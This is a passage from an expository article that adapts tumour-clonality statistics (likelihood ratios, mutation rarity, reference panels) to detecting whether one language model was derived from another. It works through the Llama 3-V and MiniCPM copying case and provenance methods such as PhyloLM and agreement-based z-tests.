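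A simplified calculation, with ξ fixed at 0.25, shows how much this difference matters. A match on H1047R has a likelihood ratio of 2.9, and a match on a mutation with a rate of 0.001 has a ratio of 287. Before sequencing, the odds of a common origin are 0.059 to 0.941, or 0.063. The H1047R match raises them to 0.18, a probability of 15%, while the rarer match raises them to 18, a probability of 95%.

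Each rare private mutation then multiplies the odds by about 0.86. The table applies this to the six women, with a rate of 0.001 for every mutation except H1047R.

| Patient | Matches | Private mutations | Likelihood ratio | Probability of common origin | Matches as a share of all mutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 3 rare | 1 | about 20 million | over 99.9% | 75% |
| 48 | 2 rare | 1 | about 70,000 | over 99.9% | 67% |
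| 8 | 1 rare | 6 | 114 | 88% | 14% |
| 67 | H1047R | 3 | 1.8 | 10% | 25% |
| 75 | H1047R | 5 | 1.3 | 8% | 17% |
| 63 | H1047R | 10 | 0.6 | 4% | 9% |

Patient 63's probability is below the base rate of 5.9% because her ten private mutations outweigh her one match, a common mutation. Women with no match now also get different probabilities. The probability is about 4% for the woman with three private mutations and 0.4% for the woman with 18.

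Other evidence supports the division between rare and common matches. Begg and colleagues found that the clinical records and the larger gains and losses of DNA were consistent with metastasis in all three women with rare matches.

The base rate is uncertain, because three related pairs out of 49 are compatible with a true proportion from about 1.3% to 17%. Over that range, the probability that a pair is related given a rare match alone runs from 79% to 98%, so the conclusion holds. Given a match on H1047R alone, it runs from 4% to 37%.

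Three matches on H1047R are also slightly more than chance would predict. If the other 46 pairs were all independent, the expected number sharing the mutation would be about 0.9, and three or more would share it only about 5.5% of the time. One of the three pairs may be related, or independent tumours in the same woman may resemble each other more than tumours in different women do, which would make the true chance rate higher than 0.137².

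### When the estimate of π falls to zero

The 2019 paper corrects a fault in the original fitting method. When Mauguen and colleagues removed patients 36 and 48 from the data, the original method estimated π at exactly 0. With π at 0, Bayes' rule gives every remaining woman a probability of 0 regardless of the evidence, including patient 8 with her rare match.

The original calculation applied the overall proportion π to every pair when fitting the model, regardless of the strength of that pair's own evidence. Its replacement, the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, first uses provisional values of π, μ and σ to calculate each pair's probability of common origin and the likely values of its ξ. It then re-estimates π, μ and σ from those results, and repeats both steps until the values settle. It estimated π at 0.050 on the reduced data and, as before, at 0.059 on the full data.

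In simulations with 25 pairs, a true π of 0.10 and few matches per related pair, the original method estimated π as exactly 0 or 1 in 119 of 500 runs. The EM algorithm did so in 46. However, the EM algorithm underestimates π when related pairs are common but share little. With a true π of 0.75, its estimates averaged about 0.66, while the original method's averaged about 0.75.

### Early and invasive growths in the same breast

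Mauguen and colleagues first tried the model on lobular carcinoma in situ, an abnormal growth in the breast that has not invaded the surrounding tissue. For about 40 years most doctors had regarded it as a sign of increased cancer risk rather than an early stage of cancer. *Clonal relationships between lobular carcinoma in situ and other breast malignancies* (Begg, Ostrovnaya and colleagues, 2016) compared these growths with invasive cancers in the same breast. The researchers sequenced the protein-coding part of the genome, so they found far more mutations than the 254-gene panel did, a median of 33 per growth.

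Mauguen and colleagues analysed 22 pairs, of which 14 (64%) had at least one match. Their estimate of π was higher, at 75%. The eight pairs with no match had probabilities of being related between 31% and 38%. These add up to 2.75, so the model in effect counts almost three of the eight as related. The model also treats the 22 pairs as independent observations, although they came from only 12 patients.

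One pair shared a single mutation, with a rate of 0.001, and had 57 private mutations. Its probability of common origin was 94%. When Mauguen and colleagues raised the shared mutation's rate, the probability fell to 68% at a rate of 0.01 and 42% at 0.1. Dividing the odds of common origin by the prior odds gives likelihood ratios of about 5.2, 0.7 and 0.24. At a rate of 0.01, the mutations as a whole are therefore slight evidence for independence, and the probability stays above one half only because π is so high.

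The p-value changes much less. If every private mutation has a rate of 0.001, raising the shared mutation's rate from 0.001 to 0.01 moves the p-value from about 0.029 to 0.033.

The 94% also depends on π. With the same likelihood ratio of 5.2 but the base rate of 5.9% from the 49 women, the probability would be about 25%. Begg and colleagues had classed this pair as equivocal, along with the three others that shared a single mutation. An accusation that one language model derives from another usually concerns a single pair, and π can't be estimated from one pair, so the investigator has to assume a value for it or report only the likelihood ratio.

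### How strongly private mutations point to independence

Private mutations reduced the probability of being related only slowly in these 22 pairs. A pair with 61 private mutations and no match still had a 35% chance of being related. Mauguen and colleagues calculated that the chance would be 61% with 10 private mutations and 26% with 100. If ξ were 0.25 for every related pair, 61 private mutations would instead reduce the probability from 75% to about 1 in 4,000.

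The difference comes from the estimated spread of ξ. The fitted μ and σ imply that half of related pairs have a ξ below about 0.10 and a tenth have one below 0.016. Growths that separated that early may share none of their mutations, so the absence of a match is only weak evidence against a common origin.

This spread is hard to estimate, and the probability of common origin depends heavily on it. Ostrovnaya's guide fits the same model to 17 pairs from the same study and gets a distribution with a median ξ of about 0.34. Under that distribution, a new pair with 30 private mutations has a 2.3% probability of common origin, compared with about 48% under the estimates from the 22 pairs. In simulations similar to the 22-pair study, the individual probabilities are off by 12 percentage points on average, even when the model's assumptions are correct.

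Private traits can therefore be evidence of independence, but only if the investigator knows how much related pairs usually share. For language models, that means knowing how many of the parent model's errors a derived model usually keeps.

### Counting matches without weighing them

Bao, Messer and colleagues (2015) proposed a simpler measure in *Mutational Profiling Can Establish Clonal or Independent Origin*. Their Clonal Likelihood Score is the percentage of all observed mutations that match, so it needs no rates for individual mutations. They then tested whether there were more matches than a fixed background rate of 3% or 4% would produce.

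To choose the background rate, Bao and colleagues paired breast tumours from different women, which are certain to be independent. Of the 16,422 pairs, 98.4% had no match, and the highest score was 2.8%. Two commonly mutated genes, PIK3CA and TP53, accounted for 60% of the matches. The researchers set the background rate above anything in these data because two samples from one patient, sequenced together, may also share technical errors.

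The score worked well on tumours with many mutations. Across kidney, testicular and colorectal cancers, independent pairs scored at most 4.1% and related pairs at least 13%, apart from one pair that the original researchers had probably misclassified. But most of the related pairs were samples from a single kidney tumour, which is an easier case than a metastasis that separated early. Bao and colleagues then tested two women with cancer in both breasts. One woman's tumours scored 81%, with 50 of 62 mutations matching, and the other's scored 1%, with two of 184 matching.

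The score weights every match equally, so it can rank pairs in the wrong order. In the table above, patient 67 scores 25% for sharing a mutation found in one breast cancer in seven, while patient 8 scores 14% for sharing one found in fewer than one in a thousand. Bao and colleagues would not recommend their test for so few mutations, since they advise at least 44 if related tumours may share as little as 15% of their mutations.

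The early and invasive growths had more mutations, but the two methods still give conflicting results for them. Seven of the 14 pairs with a match have scores below 5%. One of those seven shares two of its 61 mutations (3.3%), less than the 4% background rate, yet Mauguen and colleagues give it a probability above 99%.

Weighting by rarity makes better use of genuine matches but also makes false ones more harmful. Bao and colleagues sequenced the second woman's tumours again in greater depth and confirmed neither of her two matches. If each of her 184 mutations had a rate of 0.001, the 2015 test would have given those two false matches a p-value of about 0.004 and indicated a common origin, whereas her score of 1% correctly indicated independence.

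### Three ways to get the chance rate wrong

An inherited variant that the laboratory mistakes for a mutation is a particularly dangerous false match because it is usually missing from a reference collection of tumour mutations and so gets the lowest possible rate. One such error would raise the probability for the woman with three private mutations from 4% to about 92%. Kader and colleagues therefore consider it essential to also sequence the patient's normal DNA and filter the results strictly.

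The choice of reference panel can matter almost as much. PIK3CA mutations, for example, are about four times rarer in the basal subtype than in breast cancer overall. If H1047R is rarer by the same factor, a match on it in two basal tumours has a likelihood ratio of about 9 instead of 2.9, and the probability of common origin rises from 15% to 37%. Mauguen and colleagues used the overall rate because the 49 women had tumours of different subtypes.

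Differences in mutation rates between organs can provide evidence even when no mutations match. Ostrovnaya and colleagues found that their test for tumours in different organs can then give a significant result if one tumour's mutations are typical of the organ where the other grew.

Convergence is harder to correct for, because a reference panel of different people can't show how often independent tumours in one patient acquire the same changes. Kader and colleagues suggest looking at finer detail, such as the exact points where DNA broke or which parent's copy of a chromosome changed. Independent tumours may lose the same stretch of a chromosome, but they are less likely to lose it between identical points.

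Weighting by rarity can also hide a real relationship. In one patient in the 2016 study, the early growth and the invasive cancer shared only a gain on chromosome 1 and a loss on chromosome 16. These changes occur in roughly 60% and 80% of breast cancers, so even if both were certain to be inherited, the likelihood ratio would be only about 2. The p-value was 0.31, and Begg and colleagues called the pair independent. But Kader and colleagues point out that such common changes are often the first steps towards cancer. Two growths that separated soon afterwards might share nothing else.

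Mauguen and colleagues' model assumes that mutations occur in random order, though they acknowledge that common ones may tend to come first. The 2016 data support this. Mutations in PIK3CA and in CDH1, another common breast cancer gene, often appeared in more than one growth from the same patient, while fewer than 20% of mutations overall did. If related tumours always acquired H1047R before they separated, a match on it would have a likelihood ratio of 13.6. For a woman with that match alone, the probability that her tumours are related would then be 46% instead of 15%.

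### Second cancers in two radiotherapy trials

In *Genomic and spatial analysis of local recurrences following risk-adapted breast radiotherapy*, Lightowlers, Roman-Escorza and colleagues (2026) examined 107 pairs of tumours from two British trials, one in women at low risk of recurrence and one in women at higher risk. Their software gives rare shared genetic changes more weight and compares each pair's score with the scores of artificial pairs made from different patients. They called a pair related if its p-value was below 0.01, unrelated if it was 0.05 or more, and ambiguous in between.

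When the second tumour was in the same breast, 20 of 31 pairs in the higher-risk trial were related, compared with 7 of 21 in the lower-risk trial. Standard microscope criteria would have identified only 8 of those 27 related pairs. When the second tumour was in the other breast, 4 of 18 pairs were related in the higher-risk trial and none of 37 in the lower-risk trial. A single π for all women with cancer in both breasts would therefore be misleading. With a base rate of 4 in 18, a match on H1047R alone would mean a 45% probability of common origin. Some pairs remained ambiguous because the only mutations they shared were common ones in PIK3CA or TP53.

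Lightowlers and colleagues acknowledge the objection that tumours in one woman might resemble each other because they developed in the same body. Their artificial pairs can't rule this out, since each combines tumours from two different women. They cite an earlier study of mitochondrial DNA, a small set of genes outside the cell nucleus, which has no sites that mutate especially often. That study found identical mitochondrial mutations in 7 of 30 pairs of cancers in opposite breasts.

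Their own results also favour metastasis. All four related pairs came from the higher-risk trial, although the lower-risk trial had twice as many pairs. If sharing a body explained their relatedness, some should probably have come from the lower-risk trial, because all four would fall in the higher-risk trial by chance only about 1% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the two trials used different gene panels and the women had different kinds of tumour. But three of the four women had developed distant metastases or died by the time of the analysis, as expected if their cancer had already spread to the other breast.

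## Llama 3-V and MiniCPM: the same mistakes on unpublished data

On 29 May 2024, three developers released Llama 3-V, a language model that could also interpret images. Peng reports in the *South China Morning Post* that two of them, Aksh Garg and Siddharth Sharma, were Stanford undergraduates, and that the third, Mustafa Aljadery, was not from Stanford. Within days they were accused of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 (MiniCPM), a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. Part of the evidence was that the two models misread ancient Chinese characters in the same way.

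### The accusation and the apology

A user called pzc163 made the accusation on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The user wrote that the two models had the same structure and that their code differed mainly in formatting and variable names. They also had the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into units for the model, including special units that MiniCPM's developers had added. Llama 3-V's developers said they had taken the tokenizer from an earlier MiniCPM model, but pzc163 found that the earlier model's tokenizer file was different.

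Matching code does not show where a model's weights came from, because anyone can train new weights with published code. MiniCPM's developers, who replied in the same discussion, therefore tested Llama 3-V itself. They found that its weights ran correctly in MiniCPM's program once they had renamed the parameters. They then tested it on an unannounced experimental feature of MiniCPM, reading characters written on bamboo slips during China's Warring States period (475–221 BC). They had scanned and labelled the training images themselves and had not released them.

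The developers showed about 1,000 images of these characters to several models built on Meta's Llama 3. Llama 3-V and MiniCPM gave the same reading for 87% of the images, while no other pair of models agreed on any. The developers also reported identical errors in a second unreleased feature, WebAgent, but gave no counts.

Garg and Sharma conceded on 2 June that "our architecture is very similar". Peng reports that they apologised the next day and said they had taken the model down. In *China Daily*, Zhu and Zhao (2024) describe an apology for failing to check that the work was new. Sharma said that Aljadery had written the code and that he and Garg had helped promote the model. Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) reports that the two students admitted not crediting the Chinese researchers. An apology for unoriginal work doesn't establish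 that anyone copied weights, so the shared errors still matter as evidence of copying.

### What the counts of shared errors mean

MiniCPM's developers counted 236 wrong readings by Llama 3-V and 194 by MiniCPM, with an overlap of 182. They did not say whether the 182 are images that both models misread or only those that both misread in the same way. If there were exactly 1,000 images, we can work out which from the other figures.

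If both models misread the same 182 images, then at least one of them misread 236 + 194 − 182 = 248 images, and both read the other 752 correctly. They gave the same reading for 870 images, so they made the same mistake on 870 − 752 = 118. The overlap of 182 can't be the number of identical mistakes, because the models would then have agreed on at least 752 + 182 = 934 images, or 93%, rather than the reported 87%.

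The two models therefore made the same mistake on about 118 of the 182 images that both misread, or 65%. Because the 87% is rounded, the 118 could be off by about five in either direction.

This 65% is barely above the 60% average that Kim and colleagues found for pairs of models on questions with three wrong options, but it is stronger evidence because there are far more possible mistakes. A model that misreads a character can answer with any of thousands of others, and no other pair in the test ever gave the same reading.

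The 182 images that both models misread are weaker evidence than the 118 identical mistakes. If the models' errors were independent, both would have misread about 46 of the same images (236 × 194 / 1,000), but some images are probably harder to read than others, and two unrelated models would both tend to misread those.

Llama 3-V also misread 54 images that MiniCPM read correctly, while MiniCPM misread only 12 that Llama 3-V read correctly. MiniCPM's developers offered added noise as a possible explanation. They followed another user's instructions to make a noisy version of MiniCPM, and its results were nearly identical to Llama 3-V's. Random changes to a trained model should cause more errors than they fix, which fits the imbalance. However, a weaker model trained separately would also make more errors, so the imbalance alone can't establish copying.

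### Why mistakes are better evidence than correct answers

Two models can agree on a correct answer because it is correct. Llama 3-V read 76% of the images correctly and MiniCPM 81%, so even if their errors were independent, both would have been right on about 62% of the images. Correct readings are common among models that can read the script, so the likelihood ratio 1/p for a match on one is close to 1. An image can be misread in many ways, so p for a particular wrong reading can be very small.

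The correct readings were still informative because so few models could read the script. MiniCPM read 806 images correctly and agreed with no model except Llama 3-V, so every other model must have misread all 806. SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* reports that Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor on the MiniCPM team, said the labelled images had never been public. Llama 3-V's ability must therefore have come from MiniCPM, from a leak of its training images, or from some other labelled collection of slips.

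The mistakes help to distinguish these explanations. If a team had obtained only the images and trained its own model, that model would mostly learn the correct readings, and many of its errors would be new. A copy of MiniCPM's weights would reproduce MiniCPM's errors as well as its correct readings. A student model distilled from MiniCPM's readings might do the same, but the matching code and the result with the noisy version favour copied weights.

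Two models could make some of the same mistakes without copying, because characters may look alike or both models may have trained on the same mislabelled image. The other models in the comparison can't show how often this happens, since they could not read the script. A better control would be a second model trained on the same images from different starting weights. MiniCPM's developers reported no such experiment in their reply.

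### The tumour test with wrong answers as traits

The numbers in this section's example are invented. Each trait is a specific wrong answer to an open question. Two models give 20 rare wrong answers between them. Three are matches, given by both models, and 17 are private, given by only one. An investigator puts the same questions to a reference panel of 200 other models, and none gives any of the 20 answers.

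Ostrovnaya and colleagues' rule for unseen mutations, applied to the 200 panel models and the two being compared, gives p = 1/202. If the two models are independent, the chance that an answer found in at least one of them is found in both is q = p/(2 − p) = 1/403. The expected number of matches among the 20 answers is therefore 20/403, or about 0.05.

All 20 traits have the same rate, so the p-value is just the probability of three or more matches. There are 1,140 ways to choose three answers out of 20, which gives the probability of exactly three:

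1,140 × (1/403)³ × (402/403)¹⁷ = 0.0000167

Adding the small probability of four or more raises this to 0.0000169, or about 0.00002.

With a panel of only 20 models, p is 1/22 and q is 1/43. It is now easier to subtract the probabilities of zero, one and two matches from 1:

1 − 0.625 − 0.297 − 0.067 = 0.011

Finally, suppose that the two developers trained on some of the same unusual documents, and that this raises the true chance of a match to 10% for each observed trait. The same subtraction gives:

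1 − 0.122 − 0.270 − 0.285 = 0.323

The table also gives the likelihood ratio, calculated with the clonality signal that fits the data best.

| Assumption | Chance of a match per trait (q) | Expected matches | Chance of 3 or more | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of 200, p = 1/202 | 1/403 | 0.05 | 0.00002 | 14,500 |
| Panel of 20, p = 1/22 | 1/43 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 25 |
| Shared training data | 1/10 | 2.0 | 0.32 | 1.3 |

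Every row uses the same answers from the two models, but the evidence ranges from very strong to almost worthless because the assumed chance of a match changes.

Training data that every developer uses would not produce the result in the last row, because the panel models would repeat its errors too. If each model had a 10% chance of giving a particular wrong answer, 200 independent models would all avoid it with probability 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion. But data that the two developers share and the panel's developers lack, such as recent web pages or a specialised archive, could produce the same result without a common ancestor. Convergence between two tumours in one patient poses the same problem.

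### How often separately built models make the same mistake

Multiple-choice tests provide the most data on shared mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' collection of 349 models, every pair agreed on wrong answers more often than if they had chosen at random. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing a developer added 6.6.

Some of this agreement comes from the answer options. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o nine questions about passages of text but left out the passages. He asked each question 1,200 times, with the options in random order. On three of the nine, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When he also removed the questions and left only the options, the model still strongly preferred some of them. Unrelated models may therefore choose the same wrong option.

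Open answers avoid this problem, but unrelated models can still invent the same thing. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studied models that refer to nonexistent software components when writing code in the programming language Rust. For each pair of models, the researchers divided the number of inventions that both produced by the number that either produced. This is the share of observed traits that match, so it can be compared directly with q. It averaged 0.44 for invented modules and 0.16 for other inventions. The researchers suggest that gaps in the training data confuse different models in similar ways.

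At a chance rate of 16%, two models with 20 inventions between them would share at least three about 64% of the time. The 10% in the worked example is therefore not extreme. But the Rust figures include inventions that a panel would show to be common, while the example uses only answers that no panel model gave.

The same measure gives 38% for Llama 3-V and MiniCPM, which together made 312 distinct mistakes (236 + 194 − 118) and shared 118 of them. This is lower than the average for invented Rust modules, but it is much stronger evidence because no other pair in the bamboo test shared any mistakes.

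Models match by chance less often on obscure facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on 1,311 questions, many of them about little-known places, institutions and computer scientists. On the rare facts, pairs of models that Li classes as independently trained gave the same wrong answer less than 10% of the time, while pairs with a shared base did so at least 30% of the time.

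The worked example could fall between these ranges. Suppose the two models both got the same 11 questions wrong, giving the same wrong answer to three and different wrong answers to eight, and only one of them got a twelfth wrong. They would have given 20 distinct wrong answers and agreed on 27% of the questions both got wrong. If unrelated models agreed on 10% of such questions, three or more matches in 11 would occur by chance about 9% of the time. If they agreed on 2%, that many matches would occur about 0.1% of the time. Li's upper limit for independent models is therefore too loose to decide a case with so few questions, and the investigator would need a more exact rate.

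Separately developed models can make similar errors even on specialised subjects. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) collected 12,000 answers about 300 writing systems from models made by four competing organisations. The models tended to err in almost the same directions on the same features, which the study attributes to the web text they all train on. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But that figure can't be converted into a rate of identical mistakes, because an unexpected event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction.

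### A chance rate taken from other models

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measure shared errors in a way that closely resembles the conditional tumour test. They gave 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For every pair of models, they excluded the cases where both were right and calculated how often the two gave the same wrong answer in the rest.

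They estimated the chance rate from the other 36 models. If the pair's overall error rates are p₁ and p₂, the expected agreement is

h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

where h is the average probability that two wrong answers from the other models are the same. The fraction is the formula for a chance match between tumours in different organs, with overall error rates in place of mutation rates. If two models each fail 20% of the time and h is 0.5, they should share a wrong answer in about 5.6% of the cases where at least one fails.

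This formula corrects for attractive wrong answers but not for hard questions. If the two models failed exactly the same questions because the questions were hard, the figure would be 50% instead of 5.6%.

Tieman and Markou also compared the models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts by measuring how well pairs of replies compressed together, after correcting for length and the characters used. Models with less similar replies shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was only −0.22, but it suggests that some pairs have a higher chance rate than others, which a single rate for the whole panel would miss. Tieman and Markou suspect that similar training data and methods, and possibly distillation between models, have made the models alike.

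Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that measured excess agreement depends heavily on the correction for difficulty. They reanalysed Kim and colleagues' two collections with a statistical model that gives every question and answer option its own difficulty. Most of the apparent excess agreement shrank, and some pairs went from a strong positive correlation to a slightly negative one.

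That result has two possible explanations. The models' errors may be independent once question difficulty is taken into account, or the models may be so alike that their shared habits are counted as question difficulty. Jo and colleagues showed that the second can happen. When they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models looked almost uncorrelated, and their correlations appeared only as the researchers added models from other companies.

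They also prove that a sufficiently flexible model of independent errors can reproduce any pattern of agreement. An investigator therefore has to decide beforehand which similarities count as ordinary. If the aim is to detect copying, the investigator should exclude the accused model's known relatives when estimating how much agreement to expect by chance. Otherwise, the traits those relatives inherited will look common and become weaker evidence.

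### How many independent models a panel contains

The calculation with 200 panel models treats each one as a separate observation. Suppose instead that they are fine-tuned versions of 20 original models, ten of each, and that fine-tuning changed none of the relevant answers. The panel then provides only as much information as the 20 original models would. The correct p-value is about 0.01, and using 1/202 for p makes the evidence look about 600 times stronger than it is.

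Such a panel can also make fairly common mistakes look rare. If 5% of original models give a particular wrong answer, the chance that none of 20 gives it is 36%, compared with about 0.004% for 200 independent models.

Related models are hard to remove from a panel because developers often don't reliably document which models theirs came from. Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and *modelDNA* (2026) describes the record of which model came from which as "almost entirely on the honor system". Tests on weights can find some undeclared relatives, but they can't be run on models available only as a service.

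Models that decline to answer also reduce the effective size of a panel. Li measured how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining on the hardest questions it didn't answer correctly. The figure was 98–99% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini but only 3–4% for GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini. If 180 of 200 panel models declined to answer, we would learn little about which mistakes they would otherwise make, so the rate should be closer to 1/22 than 1/202.

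The bamboo test had a more extreme version of this problem, because a model that can't read the script makes different mistakes from one that can. Even with only four other models in the panel, the rule for unseen traits would give q = 1/11 and about 28 expected matches among the 312 mistakes, far below the 118 observed. That gap rules out coincidence between random guesses, which nobody had seriously proposed, but it doesn't show how often two models that can read the script would confuse the same characters.

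### Several mistakes with one cause

The p-value of 0.00002 also assumes that the 20 traits are independent. Suppose instead that they come in five groups of four, each about one obscure person. A model that confuses this person with somebody else may get all four answers wrong in a predictable way, so the answers in a group either all match or all differ. Three or more matches then require only one coincidence, and the probability is about 5/403, or 0.012, which is more than 700 times the original p-value.

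In simulations by Ostrovnaya and colleagues, strong correlations between mutations did not push false positives above 5%. This offers little reassurance about a p-value of 0.00002, because correlation can greatly change the probability of a rare result while hardly affecting results near the 5% threshold.

*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) identifies several ways that errors on different questions can become linked. When Ali drew a model's answers independently, he found no detectable link between questions. Links appeared when all the questions in a run shared the same worked examples in the prompt or the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for particular answer letters, which stayed with the letter when Ali rotated the options. This pattern depended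 heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

Two models that both favour the letter C would share many wrong answers for that reason alone. An investigator can reduce this risk by rotating the options and drawing each answer separately. Ali similarly counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every rotation. The remaining link between questions was barely significant, and Ali traced it to Llama-3.2-1B and two pairs of near-duplicate models in the panel.

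The 118 shared misreadings of bamboo characters are probably not independent either. If the test included several images of the same character, a model that had learned the wrong reading would repeat the mistake on each image. Counting by character would show how many separate errors the models shared, but MiniCPM's developers published only the count by image.

### Questions chosen after seeing the answers

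An investigator who asks many questions and reports only a selection can make any two models look related. Suppose the two models in the example actually gave 403 rare wrong answers between them, still with three matches. At q = 1/403, independent models would share one answer on average, and three or more about 8% of the time. Leaving out 383 of the answers that only one model gave lowers the p-value from about 0.08 to 0.00002. The investigator should fix the questions in advance and report every wrong answer to them.

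The choice of models matters in the same way. A set of 202 models contains 20,301 pairs. If all the models were independent and each pair had a 0.000017 chance of a result this strong, searching every pair would produce about 0.34 such results on average, and at least one about 29% of the time. The same result is much stronger evidence when the investigator already suspected the pair for another reason.

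In the Llama 3-V case, the matching code and tokenizer first raised suspicion. MiniCPM's developers then reported totals for the whole set of images, which is better evidence than selected examples, but they did not explain how they chose the images or how many other features they tried. For WebAgent, they gave only examples of identical errors, so no one can calculate how surprising those errors are.

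Faulty answer keys are another reason to check the questions beforehand. Bradley found seven multiple-choice questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Testing the questions on a panel of models would reveal these cases because nearly every model gives the same answer.

Errors in the answer key are harder to catch when the question is obscure. Li took many answers from Wikidata, a public database, and found that some were wrong. For example, Wikidata gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College in Pakistan, while Wikipedia gave 2017. After Li corrected such entries, answers previously marked wrong counted as correct. A panel can't expose an error in the key if only the two models being compared give the true date.

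## Fine-tuned descendants tested through their answers alone

A wrong answer key can make two unrelated models seem to share a mistake. Unfinished sentences avoid this problem because they have no right answer. For example, "Scholars carefully examined the fragile" has many reasonable continuations. Fine-tuning usually changes only some of a model's habits, so a fine-tuned model often continues such a fragment as its parent would. An investigator who sees only a model's answers can compare thousands of continuations. Unrelated models also agree on many of them, so the investigator still has to find out how much agreement to expect between unrelated models.

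### Next words as genetic variants

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method that geneticists use to draw family trees of populations. Geneticists compare how common each variant of a gene is in two populations. In PhyloLM, a model takes the place of a population, a prompt takes the place of a gene, and the possible next tokens (words or parts of words) are the gene's variants. The researchers had each model continue each prompt many times. They then calculated P(a|g), the proportion of continuations of prompt g that began with a. The similarity of two models is

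S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √( Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)² )

where each sum covers all the prompts and all the continuations. S is 1 if the models have identical proportions and 0 if they never give the same continuation. The distance between them is −log S.

For example, suppose one model continues a prompt with "the" 60% of the time and "a" 40%, while another continues it with "the" 50% of the time and "one" 50%. The top of the fraction is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the bottom is √(0.52 × 0.50) = 0.51. The similarity is therefore 0.59 and the distance 0.53.

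Models often split text into tokens differently, so Yax and colleagues compared the first four characters of each continuation. They used 128 prompts and 32 continuations of each, or 4,096 queries per model. The prompts were fragments of mathematical web pages or computer code.

This formula gives little weight to rare matches, whereas the tumour test gives them a lot. If two models both give the same continuation 90% of the time, that adds 0.81 to the numerator. If both give an unusual continuation 5% of the time, that adds only 0.0025. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of prompts. All models look alike on a prompt with one obvious continuation, and unrelated on one that every model continues differently.

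To draw a tree, Yax and colleagues gave the distances to neighbour joining, a standard algorithm in genetics. They first tried it on five fine-tuned models whose developers had disclosed their ancestry, all descended from Mistral 7B. The algorithm recovered the correct tree with the mathematical prompts. With the code prompts, it got the branches right but put the root in the wrong place.

They then compared 111 models with public weights and 45 commercial ones. Most models grouped with others of the same family, but the OPT, Pythia and Falcon families were partly mixed together. Their developers had trained at least some of these models on versions of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The tree therefore reflects shared training data as well as inherited weights. Many of the commercial models were available only as chat services, which add their own text to each prompt,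 so the researchers put those models in a separate tree.

Yax and colleagues warn that these trees can't be read like biological ones. In biology, the branching points usually represent extinct ancestors. Mistral 7B is the ancestor of many other models, but it is still available and was among the models they compared. The algorithm places every model at the tip of a branch, so a parent and its child look like siblings. It also draws a tree from any table of distances, even if none of the models are related. PhyloLM gives no p-value, so it can help researchers choose which models to investigate but can't show how strong the evidence is.

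*LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared whole responses instead of their first few characters. The researchers took 305 models' responses to 600 prompts and converted them into numbers that represent the responses' meaning. They then trained a classifier to distinguish pairs of models that Hugging Face lists as related from random pairs. In the best version, a related pair scored higher than a random pair about 99% of the time, compared with 79% for a classifier based on PhyloLM's distances.

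Many of the classifier's apparent errors were pairs from the same family, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Wu and colleagues suggest that these pairs are probably related, but that the relationship is undocumented. However, one developer's models can share training data and methods without sharing weights, and a classifier trained to tell related pairs from random ones has little chance to learn the difference.

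### Comparing the alleged parent with control models

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a statistical test for descent based on how often two models agree. The investigator gives the suspect and its alleged parent the same T unfinished sentences and records the most likely next token from each. The proportion of sentences on which they agree is μ. The investigator also measures the suspect's agreement with several control models that are not its ancestors (μ₁, μ₂ and so on). If the suspect descends from the alleged parent, μ should be higher than every control value.

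A z-test compares μ with each control's rate. The standard formula is

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √( 2m(1 − m)/T )

where m is the average of the two rates. Suppose that there are 1,000 prompts and that the suspect agrees with its alleged parent on 50% of them and with the closest control on 42%. Then z is 3.6, and the p-value is about 0.0002.

Each control adds another comparison, so Nikolić and colleagues apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets stricter limits when there are more tests. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. They link the suspect to the alleged parent only if all ten p-values pass.

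The controls serve the same purpose as the marginal rates in the tumour test. A predictable sentence raises the suspect's agreement with both the controls and the alleged parent, so it doesn't favour either. The investigator therefore doesn't have to estimate how often models in general give each continuation, or list the possible continuations.

This simple test loses information because it gives a match on an unusual token no more weight than a match on a common one. Nikolić and colleagues recovered some of that information by choosing better prompts. From each batch of 64 random prompts, they kept the one that best separated the known models. This reduced average agreement between different pretrained models from 33% to 6%. If a copy always gave its parent's token, a match would then multiply the odds of common origin by about 17 instead of 3. In practice, the test needed four to six times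 fewer queries to the suspect model. But prompts chosen this way are not independent, so the usual guarantees of the z-test no longer apply.

The researchers tested the method on two collections from Hugging Face. The first had ten pretrained models with roughly 1 to 4 billion weights and ten fine-tuned versions of each. The second had 57 smaller pretrained models, 383 known parent–child pairs and 148 models with no known relatives. For each suspect model, the researchers used the method to try to identify the parent from the full list of pretrained models, which also served as the controls.

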